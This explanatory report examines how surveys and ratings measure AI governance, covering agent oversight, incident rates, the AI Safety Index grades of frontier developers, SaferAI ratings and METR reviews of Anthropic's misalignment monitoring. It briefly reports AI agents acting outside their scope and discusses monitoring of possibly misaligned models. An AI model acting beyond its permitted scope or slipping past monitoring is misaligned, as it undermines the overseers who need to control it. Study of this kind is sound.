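| Formal assurance reviews found problems | 92% | Result of a check |

With 202 respondents, the margin of error is about six percentage points for the 26% figure and seven for the 47% figure, even if the sample was random.

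Almost every company has a policy, so asking about policies no longer distinguishes one large company from another. A policy is also weak evidence of control. At least 24% of the companies must have had one while being unable to detect unauthorised agents, which makes a rule against such agents hard to enforce.

The 26% figure could easily be too low. An executive whose company has never found an unauthorised agent may conclude that there are none, or that the company would notice one. To check whether it would, the security team would have to plant a harmless agent and see whether anyone noticed it.

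The 47% is the most direct evidence that organisations don't always follow their written rules. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) gives it as the share of all AI decision-makers who know that their organisation broke its rules. Neely's wording could instead mean 47% of the 91% that were piloting or using AI agents, which would be about 43% of the whole sample. Respondents can report only the cases they know about, so the true share could be higher. But one skipped form in three years counts the same as a habit of ignoring the rules, and a company with many deployments has more chances to break a rule once.

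Going by Neely's summary, EY's 92% is probably the share of companies whose reviews found any problem, rather than the share of reviews that found one. If so, a company that ran 20 reviews and found one problem would count towards the 92%. Reviewers also tend to find something, as certification auditors do when they record minor nonconformities. Neely also reports that the reviews led companies to change their deployment decisions, which matters more, but he doesn't say how often.

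EY has a commercial interest in this result. *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026) presents the survey in the assurance section of EY's website, and McLain is a leader of EY's technology risk and assurance work on AI. EY's *Know Your AI* (2023) advertises a service built around "evidence, controls and human oversight". A review that finds a fault before release is useful, but the survey can't show that companies need to buy reviews from outside, or that reviewed systems do less harm after release.

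The wording of a question about controls can greatly change the answer. In a global 2025 EY survey, 85% of executives said their companies were implementing continuous monitoring of AI agents. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) presents a newer survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, conducted with the research firm Oxford Economics. Only 6% of them had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

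Monitoring can't have collapsed in a year. An organisation counted towards the 6% only if it had three capabilities, each covering most of its agents. If 40% of organisations had each capability and the three were unrelated, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%, would have all of them. Like all-or-nothing scoring, the strict question suits safety but doesn't show which capability is missing. The 6% is also only about 105 organisations, a small sample for EY's headline about savings.

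In the same survey, 41% of leaders said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. In Grant Thornton's survey, 95% didn't permit agents to make fully autonomous, high-stakes decisions without human review. Both can be true, because an agent can approve a large purchase that a manager reviews later. Quoted separately, the two figures give very different impressions of how much freedom companies allow their agents.

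### Why incident rates range from 8% to 99%

The surveys' results differ most on how common AI incidents and losses are. In McKinsey's second survey, 8% of organisations had experienced an AI incident. In EY's 2025 global survey, reported in *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, 99% of 975 top executives said their companies had lost money because of AI-related risks.

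The two surveys counted different things. Stanford HAI gives the definition behind McKinsey's figure, which comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An incident is an event in which an AI system leads to at least one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
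- harm to property, communities or the environment

A company's own financial loss is not on the list. EY did ask about such losses, and it covered a broad range of risks. The most common were non-compliance with AI regulations (57%), damage to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). A company that loses money after missing its carbon target because its models use too much electricity would count in EY's survey, but few managers would call that an incident. A leak of customers' details would probably count in both surveys, as long as the company lost money from it.

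If a survey lists many common problems, nearly every company will report at least one. If the three risks above were unrelated, the share of companies with none of them would be 0.43 × 0.45 × 0.47, or 9%, so 91% would have at least one. The same companies probably suffer from several, which would lower the 91%, but the other risks on EY's list would raise it.

Here is a rough estimate of how much each difference between the surveys could matter:

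| Difference | Adjustment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Count only biased outputs, which are closer to the OECD's harms | EY's 99% falls to 53% |
| Threshold | Count only companies that lost more than $1 million | EY's 99% falls to 64% |
| Company size | Assume half of McKinsey's organisations were small and had no incidents | McKinsey's 8% rises to 16% |
| Respondents' knowledge | Count the 5% who answered "unknown" as having had an incident | McKinsey's 8% rises to 13% |

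Company size also affects the comparison. Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) reports that EY surveyed only companies with annual sales above $1 billion. McKinsey included smaller ones. Large companies run more systems, so more can go wrong. But even if three-quarters of McKinsey's organisations were small and none of those had an incident, the incident rate among the large ones would be only 32%.

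Adjusting EY's figure for definition and threshold gives about 34%, if biased outputs and large losses are unrelated. Adjusting McKinsey's for size and knowledge gives 26%, if all the "unknown" answers came from large organisations. The EY adjustments would then account for about 65 of the 91 points between the surveys, and the McKinsey adjustments for about 18. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the assumptions are generous and a biased output may harm nobody. Even so, most of the disagreement seems to come from what the surveys counted.

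Surveys that define incidents differently support this. In EY's US survey, 36% had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects, according to Neely. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports that 45% of the technology executives surveyed had a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past 12 months. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* covers a survey by the research firm EMA that counted such events even if they caused no harm. Nordqvist's *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (2026) reports that about 80% of the 3,221 executives in a survey commissioned by IBM said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership within a year.

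| What counted | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as the OECD defines it | About 500 organisations of various sizes | 8% |
| Incident with material negative effects | Large US public companies | 36% |
| Confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data | US technology executives | 45% |
| AI agent acting outside its scope | Enterprises | 65% |
| AI-related incident that reached senior leaders | Organisations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe and the Gulf | 80% |
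| Financial loss from an AI-related risk | Companies with sales above $1 billion | 99% |

IBM's figure is the hardest to reconcile with McKinsey's. Incidents that reach the board sound more serious than average, so IBM's rate should be lower. Boards may hear about near misses, scams that use AI, or failures at a supplier, which need not involve harm from the company's own systems. Both surveys use the word "incident", but their figures differ by 72 points, which is a good reason not to quote either one without its definition.

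The OECD's definition is the most relevant of these to safety because it covers harm to people outside the company. The 8% is probably too low, though, because a company usually notices its own losses but may never hear from a customer its system treated unfairly. Better monitoring would raise the count. The 99% is nearly useless as a measure of safety because it doesn't distinguish a missed energy target from an injury.

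Stanford HAI also reports that organisations with incidents had more of them in the second wave. The share reporting three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 64 organisations in the first wave and 38 in the second. With so few, a 20-point rise is only just larger than chance would usually produce. The share that rated their own incident response "good" or "excellent" fell from 67% to 42%, which is somewhat stronger evidence of a change. Organisations may have handled incidents worse or judged themselves more strictly.

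### Who answers

An executive usually hears about policies, budgets and the incidents that reach the board. A risk officer sees the incidents that staff report, and an engineer sees the unreported alerts and the checks that somebody turned off to meet a deadline. The three could therefore give very different answers to the same questionnaire, even if they all answered honestly.

Gradient Flow surveyed 351 people between February and May 2025 and published some answers by role. It recruited them through newsletters, industry partners and advertising, and analysed 316 whose organisations were interested in generative AI. About 43% were "technical leaders", a group that combines engineering managers with directors and vice-presidents, so the published answers still don't show how on-call engineers responded.

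| Practice | Technical leaders | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on using AI | 74% | 75% |
| Response playbook for AI incidents | 53% | 54% |
| Monitoring AI systems in production | 55% | 48% |
| Process for following new regulations | 62% | 68% |
| Regular AI literacy training | 8% | 22% |

The differences are larger than they look, because the right-hand column includes the technical leaders. Without them, the column would show roughly 43% for monitoring and 33% for literacy training. Respondents in different roles agree about policies and playbooks, which anyone can look up. They disagree more about what happens in practice, and technical leaders don't always give the more favourable answer.

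This fits the idea that people report what they see in their own jobs, but it doesn't prove it. The technical leaders worked at different organisations from the other respondents, and more of them already had an AI system in production, so their companies may actually monitor more. Researchers would have to question several people at the same company to separate the two explanations.

Answers depended on the wording of the question at least as much as on the respondent's role. In the same survey, 65% said their organisation trained employees every year in the safe development and use of AI, but only 22% listed regular AI literacy training among their governance measures. Gradient Flow warns that its yes-or-no questions do not measure quality. Its report also gives two figures for the share of small companies that monitor their systems, 9% and 29%. Pacific AI, which sells AI governance products,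 sponsored the survey.

Security chiefs are much more pessimistic about controlling AI agents than the executives in EY's US survey. In a survey of 235 chief information security officers and other senior security leaders, reported by Dataconomy, 95% doubted that they could detect or contain misuse of AI agents, and three-quarters had already found unauthorised AI tools in their systems. Only 26% of EY's respondents said they couldn't detect unauthorised agents. Part of the gap comes from the wording, because people admit to a doubt more easily than to an inability, and containing misuse is harder than detecting it. Saviynt, a co-publisher of the report, sells software for controlling who and what has access to company systems, so it benefits from a high figure. But security chiefs look for this kind of problem as part of their job, and the unauthorised tools they found are better evidence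 than what respondents in either survey said about their own abilities.

EY's global survey tested what executives know instead of asking what they believe. It gave them five AI-related risks and asked them to match each with the right controls. These are the shares that got all five right:

| Role | All five correct |
|---|---|
| Chief information and technology officers | About 25% |
| Chief AI and digital officers | 15% |
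| All executives | 12% |
| Chief risk officers | 11% |
| Chief executives and chief operating officers | 6% |
| Chief marketing officers | 3% |

Someone with a 65% chance of being right on each risk would get all five right only 12% of the time (0.65 to the fifth power). By the same calculation, technology chiefs would be right on each risk about 76% of the time and chief executives about 57%, a real difference but a smaller one than that between 25% and 6%. EY, which sells advice on controls, also decided which answers were correct.

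The test still matters for interpreting other surveys, because the respondents are most often top executives. The first wave of EY's survey (EY, 2025) found that chief executives were more worried about AI risks than their colleagues. They may be right to worry, but an executive who can't match a risk with its control is not a reliable source on whether the control is working. EY highlights that chief risk officers, who are responsible for these risks, scored "slightly below average", but the difference is one percentage point.

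## Grading the developers of the most capable AI models

The surveys so far mostly cover companies that use AI, and there are many thousands of those. Only about ten companies are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, so a sample survey is a poor way to study them.

So few developers make the most capable models that researchers can look at all of them instead of sampling. A few refusals also add far more uncertainty than they would in a large survey. Suppose five of nine developers answer a questionnaire, and four of the five report a tested shutdown procedure. The true share among the nine could be anywhere from 44% to 89%, depending on the four that didn't answer. Even a precise average would be of limited use, because one careless developer can do great harm however careful the others are. Readers need to know which company does what, whereas Reuel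 and colleagues kept executives' answers anonymous to encourage honesty.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies by name. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, publishes the index twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition is the fourth.

### From evidence to a grade

The institute chose nine companies, based mainly on which had leading models on the Arena leaderboard in April 2026 and were still investing in new ones. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model among the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it in for one more edition.

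It then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. All but two come from the previous edition, and the new ones cover serious incidents and military use.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities; outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on public safety benchmarks; serious incidents; military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company's published plan identifies and treats extreme risks |
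| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities; monitoring of models used inside the company |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure; protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing the instructions given to models; reporting incidents; positions on new laws |

Most of the evidence comes from public sources, such as companies' technical documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June 2026. The institute also emailed each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies rarely disclose, including whistleblowing policies, outside testing and their own staff's use of new models.

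Seven outside experts received the evidence and gave the companies letter grades by domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one expert could treat a missing safeguard as decisive while another treated it as a minor fault.

The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the US university scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0, with steps in between for plus and minus. It averages the reviewers' grades for a company in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. If three reviewers gave a company B, C+ and C in one domain, its domain score would be (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 3, or about 2.43.

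Because the domains count equally, a company can make up for an F for controlling future AI with a good grade for sharing information. If each company's overall grade were its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F.

### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
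|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
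| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety is the weakest domain, with six Fs and nothing above a D+. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leading companies. Those companies scored higher than the rest because of their research and support for outside researchers.

Some of the reviewers' specific findings are more useful than the letter grades. No company had tested the flagship model under review in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using its model widely for some time before outside testing finished, so any danger from that internal use went largely unexamined.

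Reviewers also asked who can stop a system. At OpenAI, senior leaders can override the internal group that advises on safety. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could halt a model's release without the agreement of top executives.

### Why the letters and the scores don't match

Anthropic's overall score can't be reproduced from its six domain letters. They convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but the published score is 2.66. The difference is most likely because the institute rounds down when it converts scores to letters. A domain score of 2.65 would then appear as a C+, because it falls short of the 2.7 needed for a B-.

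The same comparison for the other companies supports this:

| Company | Published score | Average of the six letters | Published letter | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | F | D- |
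| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | F | F |

The institute appears to round scores down when it converts them to letters. All nine published scores are higher than the averages of the letters, and some would probably be lower if the institute rounded to the nearest letter. Anthropic's overall grade also fits this pattern, since its score of 2.66 is closer to a B- than to the C+ it received.

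Two of the institute's headline findings depend on rounding down, namely that no company scored above a C+ and that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. Rounding down is a reasonable convention, and the institute does call the values "grade boundaries", but with rounding to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have a B- and only Mistral would fail. The numerical scores are therefore a better guide than the letters, although a handful of expert opinions can't justify two decimal places.

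Rounding probably also explains the most important inconsistency in the report. The table gives OpenAI a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition, while the results text gives it a C+ for the same score of 2.28. That score is only 0.02 below the C+ boundary, so the apparent decline may mean very little.

The other inconsistencies are smaller:

- The text says that OpenAI leads in risk assessment, but the table shows three companies with a C+. OpenAI may be ahead before rounding, which readers can't check because the table gives only letters for the domains.
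- The text says that no company exceeds a C- in existential safety. That is true, but the highest grade in the table is a D+.
- The methodology summary mentions "eight companies" and then lists nine. The Future of Life Institute has the correct number on the index's web page.
- The text describes a survey of 35 questions, while the table of contents lists sections that add up to 34.

None of these affects the order of the companies, but they are a reason to check any claim in the text against the table.

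### The companies that didn't answer

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't, though xAI had responded in earlier editions. The five companies that responded also have the five highest scores, averaging 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the other four.

Companies that don't return the survey stay in the ranking, but not returning it counts against them because reviewers have less evidence of good practice to consider and because returning the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. In an ordinary survey, by contrast, nonresponse tends to make the average look better, because companies with little to show are less likely to respond.

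That indicator has little direct effect. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, it would make up one-sixtieth of the overall score, so raising it from an F to an A would add about 0.07. That could have put Z.ai ahead of Alibaba Cloud, since their scores differ by only 0.01, but no other company that answered scored close to one that didn't.

The missing evidence could matter more. Nearly half of the survey is about whistleblowing policies. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published theirs, so the survey gives other companies a chance to get credit for policies they keep private. But answering doesn't guarantee a good grade. Z.ai returned the survey and still got an F for governance, while Alibaba Cloud didn't return it and got a D-. Much of the difference between 1.83 and 0.58 is probably because companies with more developed safety practices are more willing to describe them.

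There is a case for rewarding companies that answer, because a developer that lets outsiders examine its practices is easier to hold to account. But it would be cleaner to report separately whether a company answered, because a company with good unpublished safeguards currently loses credit for the safeguards and then a little more for not describing them.

### Weak practice or weak disclosure?

The institute acknowledges that its evidence makes it "difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". It can't verify what companies report, so it has to assume that their official documents are truthful. It also avoids indicators for which there is little public evidence. For example, the index doesn't grade how much companies spend to protect their models from theft, although a thief could strip a stolen model of every safeguard.

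Reviewers differed in how they treated missing information. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation. An F can therefore reflect either bad practice or missing evidence, as can a low score in Dotan and colleagues' model.

Comparing the grades for risk assessment and current harms helps to separate practice from disclosure. Risk assessment grades depend heavily on what companies publish about their testing. Current harms grades depend partly on benchmarks that outsiders can run on a model themselves, so disclosing little hurts a company's grade less. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each have an F for risk assessment but a C- for current harms, which is better than Meta's D-. Their low overall scores may well be due in part to poor disclosure.

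That explanation works less well for the bottom three. Mistral and DeepSeek also performed poorly on the benchmarks. Reviewers failed xAI on current harms largely because of reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors. These companies would probably get low grades even if they published much more.

The comparison is rough, because a model can do well on a benchmark even if its developer has no plan for an emergency. The domain also covers incidents, and journalists have more incidents to find at a company with billions of users, such as Meta.

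Silence about safety frameworks is also more telling than most, because regulators, customers and rivals look for these documents and five of the nine companies have published one. (The index includes notes on Chinese regulation so that reviewers can judge the silence of Chinese companies in context.)

Companies that publish more about safety don't necessarily do more. The Future of Life Institute calls stated commitments an unreliable proxy for practice, because leaders' reassurances at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match what the companies do. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Yet a large part of its index, including the whole domain on safety frameworks, grades what companies have written.

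### A campaigning organisation as examiner

The Future of Life Institute, which chose the indicators, campaigns for tighter control of AI. One indicator is whether the company has endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Signing it expresses a position on policy and doesn't make a company's existing models safer, so the indicator doesn't belong in a measure of safety practice.

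Its effect on the grades must be small, though. Together with the indicator for returning the survey, it makes up a thirtieth of the overall score under equal weights, or at most about 0.13 points, while Anthropic and Mistral are 2.33 points apart.

A stricter check removes both information sharing and existential safety, the domains that depend most on the institute's own priorities. On the letter grades for the remaining four domains, Anthropic averages 2.68, OpenAI 2.15, Google DeepMind 2.00 and Meta 1.25. The other five average below 0.8. The order is the same as with all six grades, so the ranking doesn't depend on sharing the institute's views about superintelligence.

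The level of the grades depends more on which domains are included. The institute says that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover strategy for existential risk, and that it included the topic because researchers regard such planning as urgent. Without that domain, the average of Anthropic's letter grades would rise from 2.55 to 2.80, which is a B-. Someone who considers existential risk remote could reasonably say that the leading companies deserve somewhat better grades, while someone who considers it the main danger would say that averaging it with five other domains makes the companies look too good.

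The institute's main defence is that independent experts do the grading. They include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The institute chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but several were already known for warning about advanced AI. On the index's web page, the reviewer David Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". He may be right, but a panel chosen by an industry group would probably have graded less harshly.

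The institute also publishes the evidence the reviewers saw, so a company that thinks its grade is unfair can point to what is missing or wrong. This is an advantage over the McKinsey and BCG surveys, whose underlying answers remain private.

However, it keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how far the reviewers agreed. If three reviewers graded a domain and one of them changed a C to a B, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.06, and OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02. Publishing the grades without the reviewers' names would show whether they broadly agreed or differed widely.

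### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, also rates frontier developers, but only on their safety frameworks, which are their published plans for managing catastrophic risks. A framework may state which dangerous abilities in a model would trigger stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria to establish what each one commits its company to do. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026.

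The ratings cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The index uses the same four headings as its indicators for safety frameworks. SaferAI also gave the institute the evidence behind the ratings, but the institute's reviewers did their own grading.

According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, SaferAI ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second in July 2025, and rated risk management weak or very weak at all 12 companies. In the Summer 2026 index, Anthropic and OpenAI again have the two highest grades for safety frameworks. The agreement between the two organisations is only modest confirmation, because their assessments use the same headings and much of the same evidence.

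The assessments differ more in which companies they can rank. At least seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues covered are not in the index, and four of the companies in the index have no framework for SaferAI to rate. The index's reviewers still gave two of those four, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, a D-, partly because both have dedicated safety teams. That is one step below the grade for xAI, which has published a framework. A rating based only on frameworks would probably put xAI much further ahead, even though the reviewers considered xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding.

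Because SaferAI's weights are fixed, two assessors who agree on every criterion must arrive at the same total, whereas two of the index's reviewers can agree on all the facts and still give different letter grades. SaferAI's method is easier to check and repeat, but it applies the same weights to every company. A reviewer with discretion can give a low grade to a framework with excellent threat analysis because nobody has the authority to enforce it.

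Neither method can establish whether a company follows its framework. A company could improve its rating just by rewriting the document, and a company that fully followed a modest framework would score lower than a company that ignored an ambitious one.

### What METR learned from an unpublished report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, has had access to some unpublished material at Anthropic, the company with the highest grade in the index.

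Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The report gives several reasons, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic considers most plausible. The public version leaves out some of the material in the internal one.

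Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR using the internal version. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also concluded, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

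Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on the internal report instead of inspecting Anthropic's systems. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and did not change its conclusions.

The index's grades can be too low when companies leave safeguards unpublished, but METR's experience shows that the grades can also be too high. A company chooses what to publish, and it may leave out examples that make a safeguard look worse.

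The effect on Anthropic's grade would probably be small. Monitoring of models used inside the company is one of the four indicators for existential safety. If reviewers weighted the four equally and lowered their view of Anthropic's monitoring from a C to an F, its overall score would fall by 0.08, and Anthropic would still rank first. The larger concern is that other indicators could have the same problem, and readers can't tell which ones from public documents alone.

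METR has also disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning on a different risk, that AI will greatly speed up research, including research on AI itself. METR saw unpublished material for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

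Giving assessors greater access makes their conclusions harder for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers advance faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement, whereas they can look up much of the evidence behind the index themselves.

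So far, this kind of access has mostly covered companies with better grades. The four highest-ranked developers in the index, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which looked at the risks of AI agents working inside the companies. Extending such reviews to the other five would help show whether their low grades come from missing safeguards or missing documents, but a company that won't return a 35-question survey is unlikely to let reviewers read its internal reports.

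## Asking experts about AI safety practice

Few outsiders get to read a developer's internal reports, so researchers have also asked experts, some of whom work at the companies. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, ran in April and May 2023. The team invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The survey is too old to describe the companies today, but it is a good example of what expert surveys can establish, because the team published how many people gave each answer.

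The experts rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from "strongly disagree" (−2 points) to "strongly agree" (2 points), or answered "I don't know". The term covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies working towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. All 50 statements had a positive average score, and the overall average was 1.39. The only statement without majority agreement was that developers should notify each other before releasing powerful models, with 42% agreeing.

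### What experts recommend and what companies do

These figures measure what experts recommend. Somebody can strongly agree that developers should rehearse a shutdown because they all do it already, or because none of them does. Schuett and colleagues also looked for public information on what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were doing at the time, and it bears little relation to the level of agreement:

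| Practice | Experts who agreed | What the team found about the companies in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside red teaming before release | 98% | Red teaming was common at all three |
| Outside audits of models before release | 98% | OpenAI had announced plans; no similar statement from the other two |
| An emergency response plan that staff practise | 96% | No public information |
| Reporting accidents and near misses | 96% | No public information on how far companies did this |
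| A risk committee on the board | 81% | No company seemed to have one |

The experts supported red teaming and outside audits equally, although red teaming was routine and outside audits were at most planned. The statement on emergency plans mentions switching off systems, so it is closely related to the problem of the company that can't stop its leaking customer-service system. The 96% agreement with that statement is good evidence that these experts wanted developers to hold drills, but it doesn't show that any developer held one.

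Schuett and colleagues suggested that companies compare the list with their own practices and look for gaps. This is a sensible use of the list because the company's records provide the information about its practices that the survey leaves out.

### The experts who didn't reply

A reply rate of 55% is high for a survey of AI researchers, but 41 people did not reply. As with the nine frontier developers, the missing answers mean that the result is only known to within a range. If *a* of the *n* experts who answer a question agree, the share among all *N* invited lies between *a* ÷ *N* and (*a* + *N* − *n*) ÷ *N*.

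The width of this range depends on how many people answered each statement, and that varied. Thirty statements were compulsory and have 51 answers each. The other 20 were optional, and only 36 to 39 people answered them. (The paper's list marks just 19 as optional, but the number of answers shows that the one on appointing a chief risk officer was optional too.)

| Statement | Agreed | Answered | Possible range among all 92 |
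|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | 50 | 51 | 54% to 99% |
| Have a plan for security incidents | 38 | 39 | 41% to 99% |
| Adopt a company-wide risk management framework | 29 | 51 | 32% to 76% |
| Notify other developers before release | 16 | 38 | 17% to 76% |

The share of all 92 experts who agree with assessing risks before release is probably near the top of the range. It would fall below 75% only if more than half of the 41 who did not reply withheld their agreement, and only one of the 51 who replied did so. The team chose all 92 for their knowledge of this field, and few of them are likely to oppose a risk assessment.

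But this is a judgement about what such people think, and the survey contains no data to confirm it. People who disliked the list, or thought AGI was far-fetched, had more reason to ignore the invitation. Non-response can be closely related to the subject of a survey. For example, all three companies with a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had ignored its questionnaire. The judgement is also much weaker for the last statement in the table, on which even respondents were divided.

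Comparing early replies with those sent after the final reminders would partly test whether people who reply differ from those who don't, since people who need several reminders are probably more like those who never reply.

### Who counts as an expert

No list of AI safety experts exists from which to draw a sample, so Schuett and colleagues had to choose the 92 people they invited. They picked sectors, then organisations, then people within them, and added some individuals at the end. They used publications and job roles as signs of expertise, and they concede that they probably favoured people they knew.

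Broadening the definition of "expert" brings in people who know AI but not AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 63% of the AI experts surveyed were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. And 58% were unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI on tasks that people struggle to check. Researchers unfamiliar with these terms may still know a great deal about testing and monitoring, so it isn't obvious that a survey of safety practice should exclude them.

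Survey organisers also tend to invite people from their professional networks. Of the 33 people who let Schuett and colleagues publish their names, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. None gave OpenAI as their employer, though some of the 18 unnamed respondents may have worked there.

A larger survey doesn't necessarily solve this. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries. They required at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research, a clearer rule than most. But they recruited partly by asking participants to nominate colleagues and partly through a public sign-up form, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. They could track invitations for only two of their four recruitment channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) took part.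 At that rate, even unanimous agreement among those who answered would prove only that at least a fifth of the people invited agreed.

### Insiders who can't speak and outsiders who can't see

Employees know most about what a developer does, but they may not be free to tell a researcher. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies held substantial non-public information about how adequate their safeguards were, and that broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from voicing their concerns. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

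Some of this has changed. According to The Information, OpenAI has dropped a policy that made departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested shares, and both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. But these laws may do little to protect employees who answer surveys. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that an older California statute protects employees who report a violation of the law to the government or inside the company. Answers to a research institute's questionnaire go to neither, and a missing shutdown drill may not break any law.

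Anonymity helps, but it makes the answers harder to verify. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, is surveying staff at six developers about raising concerns. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI asks about trivial details that only an insider would know and looks for contradictory answers. This approach should work reasonably well for describing the industry. It can't support comparisons between companies if many respondents don't name their employer, and AIWI doesn't intend to make any.

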